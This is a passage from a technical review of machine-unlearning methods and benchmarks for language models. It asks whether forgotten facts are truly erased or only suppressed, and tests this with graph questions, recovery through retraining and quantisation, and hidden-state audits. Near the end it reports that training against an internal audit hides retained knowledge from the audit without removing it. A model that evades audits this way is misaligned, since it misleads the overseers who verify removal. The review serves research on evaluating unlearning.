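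The evidence for removing supporting facts is clearer with LoRA. Training Qwen on the targets alone gave forgetting scores between −0.643 and 0.109, meaning the supporting paths had barely weakened or had become stronger. Adding the cut raised the score with every method, most of all for gradient ascent with a retain term, from −0.643 to 0.548. Plain gradient ascent reached 0.789 but lowered the model's reasoning score from 0.900 to 0.622. NPO with a retain term rose only from −0.377 to −0.051. The paper lists this as an 86% improvement, but the paths were still slightly stronger than before unlearning.

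The average forgetting score with the cut fell as the number of targets grew, from 0.99 for the 50 best-supported targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the search finds a smaller share of the paths for the additional targets.

The forgetting score leaves out the target, so a model could score 1 while still stating every target. DUMIC also scores higher for lowering the model's confidence in the facts it trains the model to forget. A more direct test would give someone the unlearned model's remaining answers and count how often they could name the target. The current results show that removing a few chosen facts can break most supporting paths, but they don't measure how much harder the target becomes to recover.

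### Inferences that don't follow a path

Wu and colleagues approach the same problem with minimal deep unlearning sets, which block every deduction of the target without removing anything unnecessary. A minimum cut is minimal in a similar sense, because restoring any of its facts would reopen a route. It is also more practical, because nobody has to write rules and the algorithm finds the set with the lowest total weight instead of sampling several sets at random. However, it requires every inference to be a chain of links from the target's head to its tail.

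Some inferences need a fact that isn't on the path. Suppose the model knows that Fred's brother is Ron, that Molly is one of Ron's parents, and that Molly is a woman. If Fred and Ron have the same parents, these facts imply that Molly is Fred's mother. But the path from Fred to Molly contains only the first two facts, and the judge may consider only those. If a strict judge rejects the path, the model could still infer the target. Even if a lenient judge accepts it, the cut can't include the fact that Molly is a woman, which might be the best one to remove. A logical rule can include all three facts.

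Checking one path at a time can also miss evidence that is convincing only in combination. For example, the judge would consider separately that Kubrick produced *The Shining* and that he co-wrote it, and might reject both as clues to the director. The search also ignores paths below a minimum length, so it may exclude such single-link clues before the judge considers them. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the judge would have received both facts together.

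The third difficulty is that someone may be able to deduce a removed fact from others. If the model forgets that Arthur's wife is Molly, but still knows that Arthur's child is Ginny and Ginny's mother is Molly, most readers would guess that Arthur and Molly are married. Wu and colleagues' procedure checks for this. In DUMIC the same problem involves a longer path, from Fred to Arthur to Ginny to Molly. The cut breaks that path only if the search goes far enough to find the path and the judge accepts it.

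### Protecting the neighbours

NEDS, the method that Dahal and colleagues propose, uses the graph to protect a target's neighbours instead. From the facts connected to the target, it selects up to ten that are most similar in meaning. The loss for a target is

L = L_NPO(target) + λ Σ w_n [−log π_new(y_n|x_n)].

The sum runs over the neighbouring facts, where x_n is the question about neighbour n and y_n is its correct answer. The weight w_n sets how much each neighbour counts, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. The first term makes the target answer less likely. The second is ordinary training on the neighbours, so it can also teach the model facts it didn't know well before.

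The table compares NEDS with plain NPO on GONE, using question-style training. Higher is better in every column.

| Model and method | Direct | Reworded | Inverse | Multi-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untreated | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
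| Mistral-7B, untreated | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

On Mistral, NEDS seems to work as intended. It produces about as much forgetting as NPO, except on inverse questions, and preserves more of the other facts. But its learning rate was a fifth of NPO's, which could also have limited the damage. On Llama, both methods used the same learning rate, and adding a term that protects neighbours produced much more forgetting and lower locality, the opposite of what one would expect. Dahal and colleagues don't explain this, and NEDS's perfect scores on Llama are doubtful because another test of NEDS on the same model gave far lower ones.

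That other test replaced some of the neighbours with random entities more than five links away. Locality was 0.882 with the proper neighbours and 0.894 when 80% of them were random. Dahal and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that choosing neighbours from the graph doesn't help, since random facts protected the model just as well. But the model had forgotten so little in this test that its locality would probably have been high with any neighbours.

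On RWKU, NEDS lowered the average score on forget probes from 79.6 to 50.9 and on neighbouring facts from 90.7 to 57.7, a larger drop. But the facts it trained the model to keep in this test didn't come from a graph, so the result is little evidence of whether protecting real neighbours would have worked.

NEDS and DUMIC can treat the same fact in opposite ways. If the target fact is who Fred's mother is, its most similar neighbours may include the fact that Ron's mother is Molly. NEDS would train the model to keep that fact, while DUMIC might remove it because it helps reveal the target.

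Protecting the target's neighbours makes sense if the operator wants to match a retrained model, or if the target has few independent supporting facts to remove. If the operator wants to keep people from working out the target, it makes sense to remove the supporting facts too.

An operator could also combine the two by finding the cut, removing it with the target, and protecting only neighbours outside the cut. In the Weasley example, the model would lose the fact about Arthur's wife, but training would protect the facts that Arthur is the father of Fred and Ron. The retain terms in the DUMIC experiments do something similar, though they don't specifically protect the supporting facts left out of the cut.

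### MAGE: a graph for choosing training examples

Both methods start from a list of target facts. Someone who wants a model to forget them may not have such a list, and sending one to the operator would reveal the private details again. A malicious user could also submit facts about somebody else. MAGE, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026, needs only a name or a short description. It builds a graph from the model's own answers and generates the training examples from that graph.

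For a famous person, the researchers ask the model ten times for short statements about them and keep the names and dates that appear in at least 20% of the replies. They then ask how each of these relates to the person and repeat the process for one more hop. Each link has a weight that shows how often one item came up when they asked about the other:

w(u, v) = mentions of v after asking about u / all mentions after asking about u.

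As with Wikipedia's hyperlinks, the links don't record a relation, so nobody can use them for logical deduction.

Random walks through the graph determine what to train on. The chance of moving to an item is proportional to its link weight divided by 1 plus the number of earlier visits to it. Suppose two items have weights of 0.6 and 0.3. At first the walk is twice as likely to go to the first item, but after two visits there its score falls to 0.2, and the second becomes more likely. This weighting favours what the model recalls most readily, but keeps training from repeating the same few facts. The model then turns each linked pair into a question with the person's name as the answer, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. Walks that avoid the person supply questions about neighbours, such as one whose answer is Ed Sheeran.

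Li and colleagues tested MAGE with Llama-2-7B on eight people from RWKU. They compared it with RWKU's training data, with ELUDe (question-answer pairs that GPT-4o writes from Wikipedia pages), and with DirectQA, which prompts the model to write questions and answers about the person. Each cell gives the score on forget probes (lower is better), then the score on neighbouring facts (higher is better). The untreated model scores 0.678 and 0.690.

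| Unlearning method | RWKU's data | ELUDe | DirectQA | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.596 / 0.638 | 0.570 / 0.654 | 0.675 / 0.667 | 0.537 / 0.638 |
| NPO | 0.640 / 0.651 | 0.369 / 0.453 | 0.684 / 0.679 | 0.330 / 0.404 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.526 / 0.645 | 0.504 / 0.581 | 0.609 / 0.671 | 0.486 / 0.584 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.529 / 0.644 | 0.548 / 0.632 | 0.631 / 0.665 | 0.541 / 0.616 |

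MAGE's data produced the most forgetting with three of the four methods, without using any outside text. The strongest forgetting came with NPO, but it also lowered the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general factual knowledge, from 0.406 to 0.166. ELUDe's data lowered the score by about as much. RWKU's own data barely lowered it but also removed much less of the target knowledge.

On TOFU's invented authors, MAGE did better than DirectQA but worse than TOFU's own training data. With NPO, for example, MAGE's forget quality was 0.097, against 0.054 for DirectQA and 0.165 for TOFU's data. For one author, MAGE recovered the birthplace, an award and several book titles, but missed his gender and his parents' jobs. A graph built from names and dates is likely to have this weakness because it has no obvious place for a fact like "his father was a florist".

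One result suggests that the choice of facts may not matter much. The researchers used GPT-4 to sort MAGE's training examples into correct and incorrect ones, then found that varying the share of correct examples from 0% to 100% hardly changed how much the model forgot. False statements about a person worked almost as well as true ones, perhaps because the person's name is always the answer. For example, the training may teach the model to avoid the name "Taylor Swift" after questions about pop music, whichever songs the questions mention.

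Training only towards the name could also leave the fact intact in the other direction, since models often store a fact and its reverse separately. After gradient ascent with MAGE's examples, the score on RWKU's questions fell from 0.672 to 0.429, but the score on its fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 0.679 to 0.637. Part of that difference may come from the format, because all the training examples were questions.

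## Whether the fact is gone or only the answer is suppressed

A model gets a perfect forgetting score on GONE if none of its answers shares a word with the reference answer, and it can do that without having lost the fact. For example, if the question is who directed *The Shining*, each reply in the table would score 1.

| Cause | Example of a reply | Checks that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Count the refusals; ask for the same fact as a fill-in-the-blank sentence |
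| Wrong answer | "Martin Scorsese" | Sample several answers; examine the model's internal states; train it further on other forgotten facts |
| Garbled answer | "of of the of" | Read the output; test fluency |
| Broken format | An empty line, or the right name in Cyrillic letters | Read the output; have a judge compare meanings |
| General damage | A wrong answer to this and most other questions | Ask about neighbouring facts; run a reasoning benchmark |

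Word matching can also mark a correct answer as wrong. Qian and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "soccer" when the reference is "association football". ROUGE-L scores that answer 0, which a forgetting score would count as complete forgetting.

Wrong answers are the hardest to interpret, because a model that never learned the fact would also guess. If a model answers "Martin Scorsese" when the correct answer is Kubrick, we can't tell from the reply whether the model has lost the connection with Kubrick or has only learned to avoid his name.

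### In-context unlearning on GONE

In-context unlearning only adds an instruction to refuse to the prompt, but on Llama-3-8B it had a perfect efficacy score of 1.000 on direct questions. Dahal and colleagues searched the replies for typical refusal phrases and found them in 71.5%, which they rightly treat as a sign of suppression.

On Mistral-7B, in-context unlearning scored 0.981 on direct questions with a refusal rate of only 7.7%, although it left the parameters unchanged there too. Either Mistral refused in words that the search missed, or it gave wrong answers. Either way, a low refusal rate doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. NEDS has a refusal rate of 0 on both models, but so do gradient ascent, NPO and the untreated models.

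The instruction also lowered locality on Llama from 0.728 to 0.273. This drop may reflect refusals rather than lost facts, because the instruction tells the model to refuse any question about the target or its attributes, and GONE's retained facts are about the same entity as the target. If "target" in the instruction means that entity, the model was also told to refuse questions about the retained facts. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-3.1-8B. Under in-context unlearning, the model answered only 34.2% of questions about facts one link away from the forgotten person, but 93.4% of questions about common relations elsewhere, such as who somebody's spouse is. Locality can therefore fall even when the model still has the retained facts.

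### The Knowledge Connectivity Score

Dahal and colleagues introduce the Knowledge Connectivity Score (KCS), the average ROUGE-L recall over reworded, inverse and multi-hop questions about the target, to distinguish deep erasure from surface refusal. They report how much the score changes during unlearning, and a larger fall is better. On Llama, the published change was −0.18 for NPO and −0.52 for NEDS, although neither figure matches the scores by question type. They take NEDS's fall in KCS and its refusal rate of 0 as confirmation that the knowledge is "removed, not hidden".

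The score can't support that conclusion because it measures the same thing as efficacy. Efficacy is 1 minus ROUGE-L recall, so

KCS = 1 − average efficacy on reworded, inverse and multi-hop questions.

Applying this formula to the main results for Llama gives a change of −0.80 for NEDS and −0.77 for in-context unlearning. Weighting each type by its number of questions gives −0.85 and −0.82. In-context unlearning removes nothing, yet its score is about 95% of the NEDS score. A model that answered every question with an empty line would score better than both, at about −0.90.

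Only the refusal rate separates the two methods in this argument, and wrong or garbled answers don't count as refusals. KCS is still a reasonable summary of how far forgetting spreads, but it scores each question separately, so it doesn't measure whether the remaining facts connect. Dahal and colleagues suggest adding tests of the model's internal states in future work.

### Two results that don't fit the perfect score

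Dahal and colleagues also report the probability of the answers to GONE's questions. For NEDS on Llama, the average on direct questions about forgotten facts falls from 0.943 before unlearning to 0.786 after, which is hard to reconcile with an efficacy of 1.000.

If this is the probability of the whole correct answer, it is possible to work out how hard. An answer with a probability above one half has no token with a probability below one half, so a model that always picks the likeliest next token will produce it. Only answers at or below one half can be lost. If the average probability is P, these make up at most 2(1 − P) of the questions, so

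efficacy ≤ 2(1 − P).

| Llama-3-8B | Direct efficacy in the main results | Answer probability, forgotten facts | Highest efficacy this allows | Answer probability, retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.074 | 0.943 | 0.114 | 0.916 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.953 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.884 | 0.232 | 0.904 |
| DPO | 0.628 | 0.896 | 0.208 | 0.930 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.428 | 0.852 |

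The untreated model stays within the limit, but all four treated models in the table exceed it, so the problem isn't specific to NEDS. A fifth method, gradient descent, stays within the limit (an efficacy of 0.134 against 0.244) but removed very little. The other four may exceed it because the probability means something else or because the numbers come from different training runs.

Dahal and colleagues call their measure a "token-level" probability but don't give a formula. If they averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, a model could give the first token almost no probability and still get a high average. For example, a five-token answer with a first-token probability near 0 and a probability of 0.98 for each of the other four would average about 0.78. However, the average log probabilities of retained and forgotten facts differ by only 0.079. A first-token probability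 of 0.001 would lower the average log probability of a five-token answer by about 1.4, so this explanation works only if the average for retained answers fell by almost as much.

Dahal and colleagues may instead have measured the probability of whatever answer the model gave. That would explain why the figure rises to 0.995 after gradient ascent, which is supposed to make the correct answer less likely. But then they would be wrong to read a low value as a sign of forgetting.

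The second puzzle comes from the test that replaced some of NEDS's neighbouring facts with random ones. Its direct scores imply that the model forgot almost nothing, with or without random neighbours.

| Measure | None replaced | 30% replaced | 50% replaced | 80% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct efficacy | 0.062 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| Multi-hop efficacy | 0.223 | 0.199 | 0.223 | 0.355 |
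| Locality | 0.882 | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.894 |

The high locality suggests that this version of NEDS changed the model very little. The direct scores could still falsely indicate recall, in which case 0.062 would mean good forgetting.

Both tests indicate that the NEDS model still has most of its target facts, so they agree better with each other than with the main results. A weaker training run could explain both results, but Dahal and colleagues don't report one. The perfect score on Llama needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

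### Leaks by reasoning structure

Qian and colleagues' leak-resistance benchmark, published in August 2026, starts from MQuAKE's Wikidata triples and from facts that a language model extracts from the Harry Potter novels. A program picks out facts that fit one of six reasoning structures, and GPT-4o turns them into a question without naming the entity that links them. For example, given that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe, GPT-4o asks for the continent without mentioning France. Another model then splits each question back into single facts. The researchers discard questions whose parts don't match the original facts or that have more than one valid answer. This leaves 500 MQuAKE questions for each structure and a smaller set from the novels.

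They tested six methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Two of the methods, PALU and attention shifting, haven't appeared here before. PALU evens out the probabilities of the most likely next tokens at the start of a sensitive answer, and attention shifting trains the model to attend less to important words in the forget set. The table shows the percentage of forgetting on Llama. A negative value means accuracy rose.

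| Question structure | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | PALU | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 11.3 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
| Denial | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.6 | 10.6 | −43.9 |
| Elimination | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Alias | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Rule applied to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | −26.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
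| Intersection | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 87.9 | 72.5 |

No structure is hardest for every method. Elimination questions leak heavily after gradient ascent, NPO and the task-vector method on all three models. On Llama, the other three methods do well on elimination and badly on denial. Chains leak more than single facts in 10 of the 18 model-method combinations, so these results don't support a general rule that chains leak more.

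PALU's results are uncertain because elsewhere in the paper, Qian and colleagues report that it achieved 93.0% forgetting on Llama with MQuAKE, which is higher than any value in its column.

### Recovery without further training

The benchmark also measures how much knowledge comes back. Qian and colleagues take the questions that the model failed after unlearning and count how many it answers correctly under three conditions:

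- They sample five answers and accept the question as recovered if at least one is right.
- They repeat key words of the question in the prompt.
- They store the parameters at lower precision, a common way to save memory, which can round away the small changes made by unlearning.

None of these supplies the missing fact or involves further training, although the paper's abstract mentions "lightweight post-unlearning adaptation". Each cell gives the percentage recovered on Llama, first for single-fact questions and then for multi-hop questions.

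| Method | Five samples | Repeated key words | Lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4 / 56.3 | 51.9 / 62.5 | 85.7 / 88.5 |
| NPO | 49.2 / 59.1 | 30.9 / 34.0 | 82.3 / 81.8 |
| Task vector | 32.6 / 44.0 | 12.9 / 16.6 | 39.0 / 47.1 |
| PALU | 4.0 / 5.9 | 0.9 / 2.4 | 4.0 / 12.9 |
| RMU | 73.5 / 76.3 | 59.2 / 59.6 | 59.2 / 76.3 |
| Attention shifting | 78.1 / 66.7 | 78.9 / 59.7 | 55.9 / 49.3 |

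Gradient ascent seemed to remove 72% of the single facts, but reducing the model's precision brought back 86% of the missing answers, leaving only about a tenth of the facts missing. Multi-hop answers came back more often than single-fact answers in 40 of 54 comparisons across all three models.

The sampling results probably include some lucky guesses. Five random guesses at a continent would include the right one about 54% of the time, and the benchmark doesn't test a model that was never trained on the facts, which would show how much guessing contributes. Guessing affects the lower-precision results less because the model gets only one attempt.

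A low recovery rate is hard to interpret too. On Qwen3-32B, sampling recovered 90.8% of single facts after attention shifting, while the other two tests recovered none. Someone using only those two would have concluded that the facts were gone. PALU resisted recovery on Llama, but the model also kept only half its original score on BIG-Bench Hard, so general damage could be part of the reason.

### Further training on other facts

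Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without reference to the model's answers. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained model's parameters and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, which is 0 when knowing one quantity is no help in guessing the other. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned parameters shouldn't be predictably different.

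Nobody can directly compute whether a large model's parameters still contain a fact, so researchers use further training as a test. They choose facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they train it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. This training can't teach the model the remaining answers, so any knowledge of them that returns must still have been in the parameters. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the remaining facts divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same training.

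The recovery rate for facts from pre-training was at least 88% with each of three unlearning methods (gradient ascent plus a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers) in runs where unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. This rate includes correct guesses, because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of its advantage over guessing had returned.

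Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on questions about facts the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, and further training still brought back much of the forgotten material. Even strong unlearning can therefore badly damage a model without removing the facts it targets.

Facts learned by fine-tuning behaved differently. After the researchers taught a model random birthdays and unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same further training, so those two methods may have removed most of the information. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, EDU-RELAT and PISTOL, may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for facts from pre-training, a problem that GONE and RWKU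 avoid.

The test can show that information remains but can't prove that the information is gone, because training on some facts might not bring back the others if the model suppressed each one in a separate part of its network. To check whether the test could detect knowledge known to be there, Deeb and Roger trained the first half of a model's layers on birthdays, then made the model unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and further training raised it to 83%.

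Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, similarly found that brief training on a small part of the forgotten text, or on related public articles, could restore answers after common unlearning methods had been applied. Their test is closer to what someone with a copy of the model might do, but it is a less clear measure of what remained in the parameters, because related articles may contain hints about the answers.

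### Traces in the model's internal states

Another approach looks for the answer inside the model when the output doesn't contain it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, audited 398 models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them, and kept only the cases where the model didn't produce any part of the name. Then they used the Jacobian lens, the decoding technique also used in DUMIC, to see whether part of the name was among the ten likeliest tokens in a band of intermediate layers. They scale the result as

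access = (unlearned − never trained) / (original − never trained).

Each term is the share of questions where the name appeared inside that model. A score of 0 matches a model that never learned about the authors, and 1 matches the original model.

The median was 0.69, and in 85% of the models the names were more accessible than in the model that never learned the facts. Models trained to say "I don't know" by one method had a median of 1.00, meaning the names were as accessible as before unlearning. The median for NPO was 0.00. This comparison separates refusal from forgetting much better than KCS does, though not every refusal method left the names so accessible. Some models trained towards refusals with DPO scored 0.15 and recovered only 2% of the tested answers after further training.

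Song and colleagues then trained selected models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher access needed fewer training steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70). For individual facts, the audit's predictions were close to chance. The audit can therefore help an operator compare models, but it can't show that a particular triple is gone.

The audit also stops working when developers train against it. Song and colleagues added a penalty for internal access, which made the knowledge harder for the audit to detect but did not remove it. The audit score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, while the share of answers that came back after further training rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

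Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain how a clean output can coexist with retained information. Their paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it*, is separate from the one by Wei and colleagues with a similar title. A model's last step multiplies its hidden state by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that, for some direction v in the hidden state,

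Wv = (λ, λ, …, λ).

If moving the hidden state along a direction v adds the same amount to every possible next token's score, information stored along v has no effect on which token comes next. Unlearning could therefore change how the model reads out a fact while leaving the fact in the hidden state. The proof shows that this is possible but doesn't establish that any particular unlearning method does it.

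To look for it in practice, they trained a small decoder on the hidden states at each layer, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. When asked a question about a BBC article whose correct answer was 2005, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 produced 2005. GONE would have scored the model's answer as complete forgetting, with no refusal. The decoder could have got a single year right by luck, but they also found substantial recoverable information across several methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

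Their unlearning method, PARS, trains the model to defeat such decoders. Song and colleagues' result gives reason to worry that the model might only learn to fool them. PARS did somewhat better than that on MUSE's news articles, where factual recall after further training was 19% lower than with SAM, a method designed to resist such training, and verbatim recall was 61% lower.

### What graph questions and recovery tests each miss

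Graph questions depend on the model's answers, so they can't distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it has learned not to state. In-context unlearning scored 0.950 on GONE's multi-hop questions without removing any facts from the model. Further training and internal audits can detect suppression even when none of the model's answers reveal the fact.

Recovery tests can miss a fact that someone can still deduce. Suppose an unlearning method erases the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt but leaves the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father that imply it. Training the model on other forgotten facts may not bring this one back, because the model no longer stores it, but anyone can still deduce it from the facts that remain.

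Under Deeb and Roger's definition, this would be a failure, because the two supporting facts are in the parameters and contain information about the answer. Their test wouldn't detect it, because it uses only facts that can't be guessed from others. The further training is a fair test because the facts are independent, but a deduction test needs facts that depend on one another, so the same set of facts can't easily be used for both.

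The tests also suit different threats. Anyone who can question a model can exploit a leak through a chain or a deduction. Further training and lower precision require a copy of the parameters, so they matter most for downloadable models. An operator who offers a model only through a website might reasonably care more about the graph questions, though sampling and repeated key words also work through a website.

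A tester could combine the two by unlearning a connected group of facts and an unrelated group together, training the model on the unrelated group, and then asking about the connected group again. If a chain question fails before the training and succeeds afterwards, the unlearning had probably suppressed one of the links rather than removed it. The same check would be useful for DUMIC, which blocks an inference by removing a few supporting facts. If those facts return after a little training on something else, the model can infer the target again.
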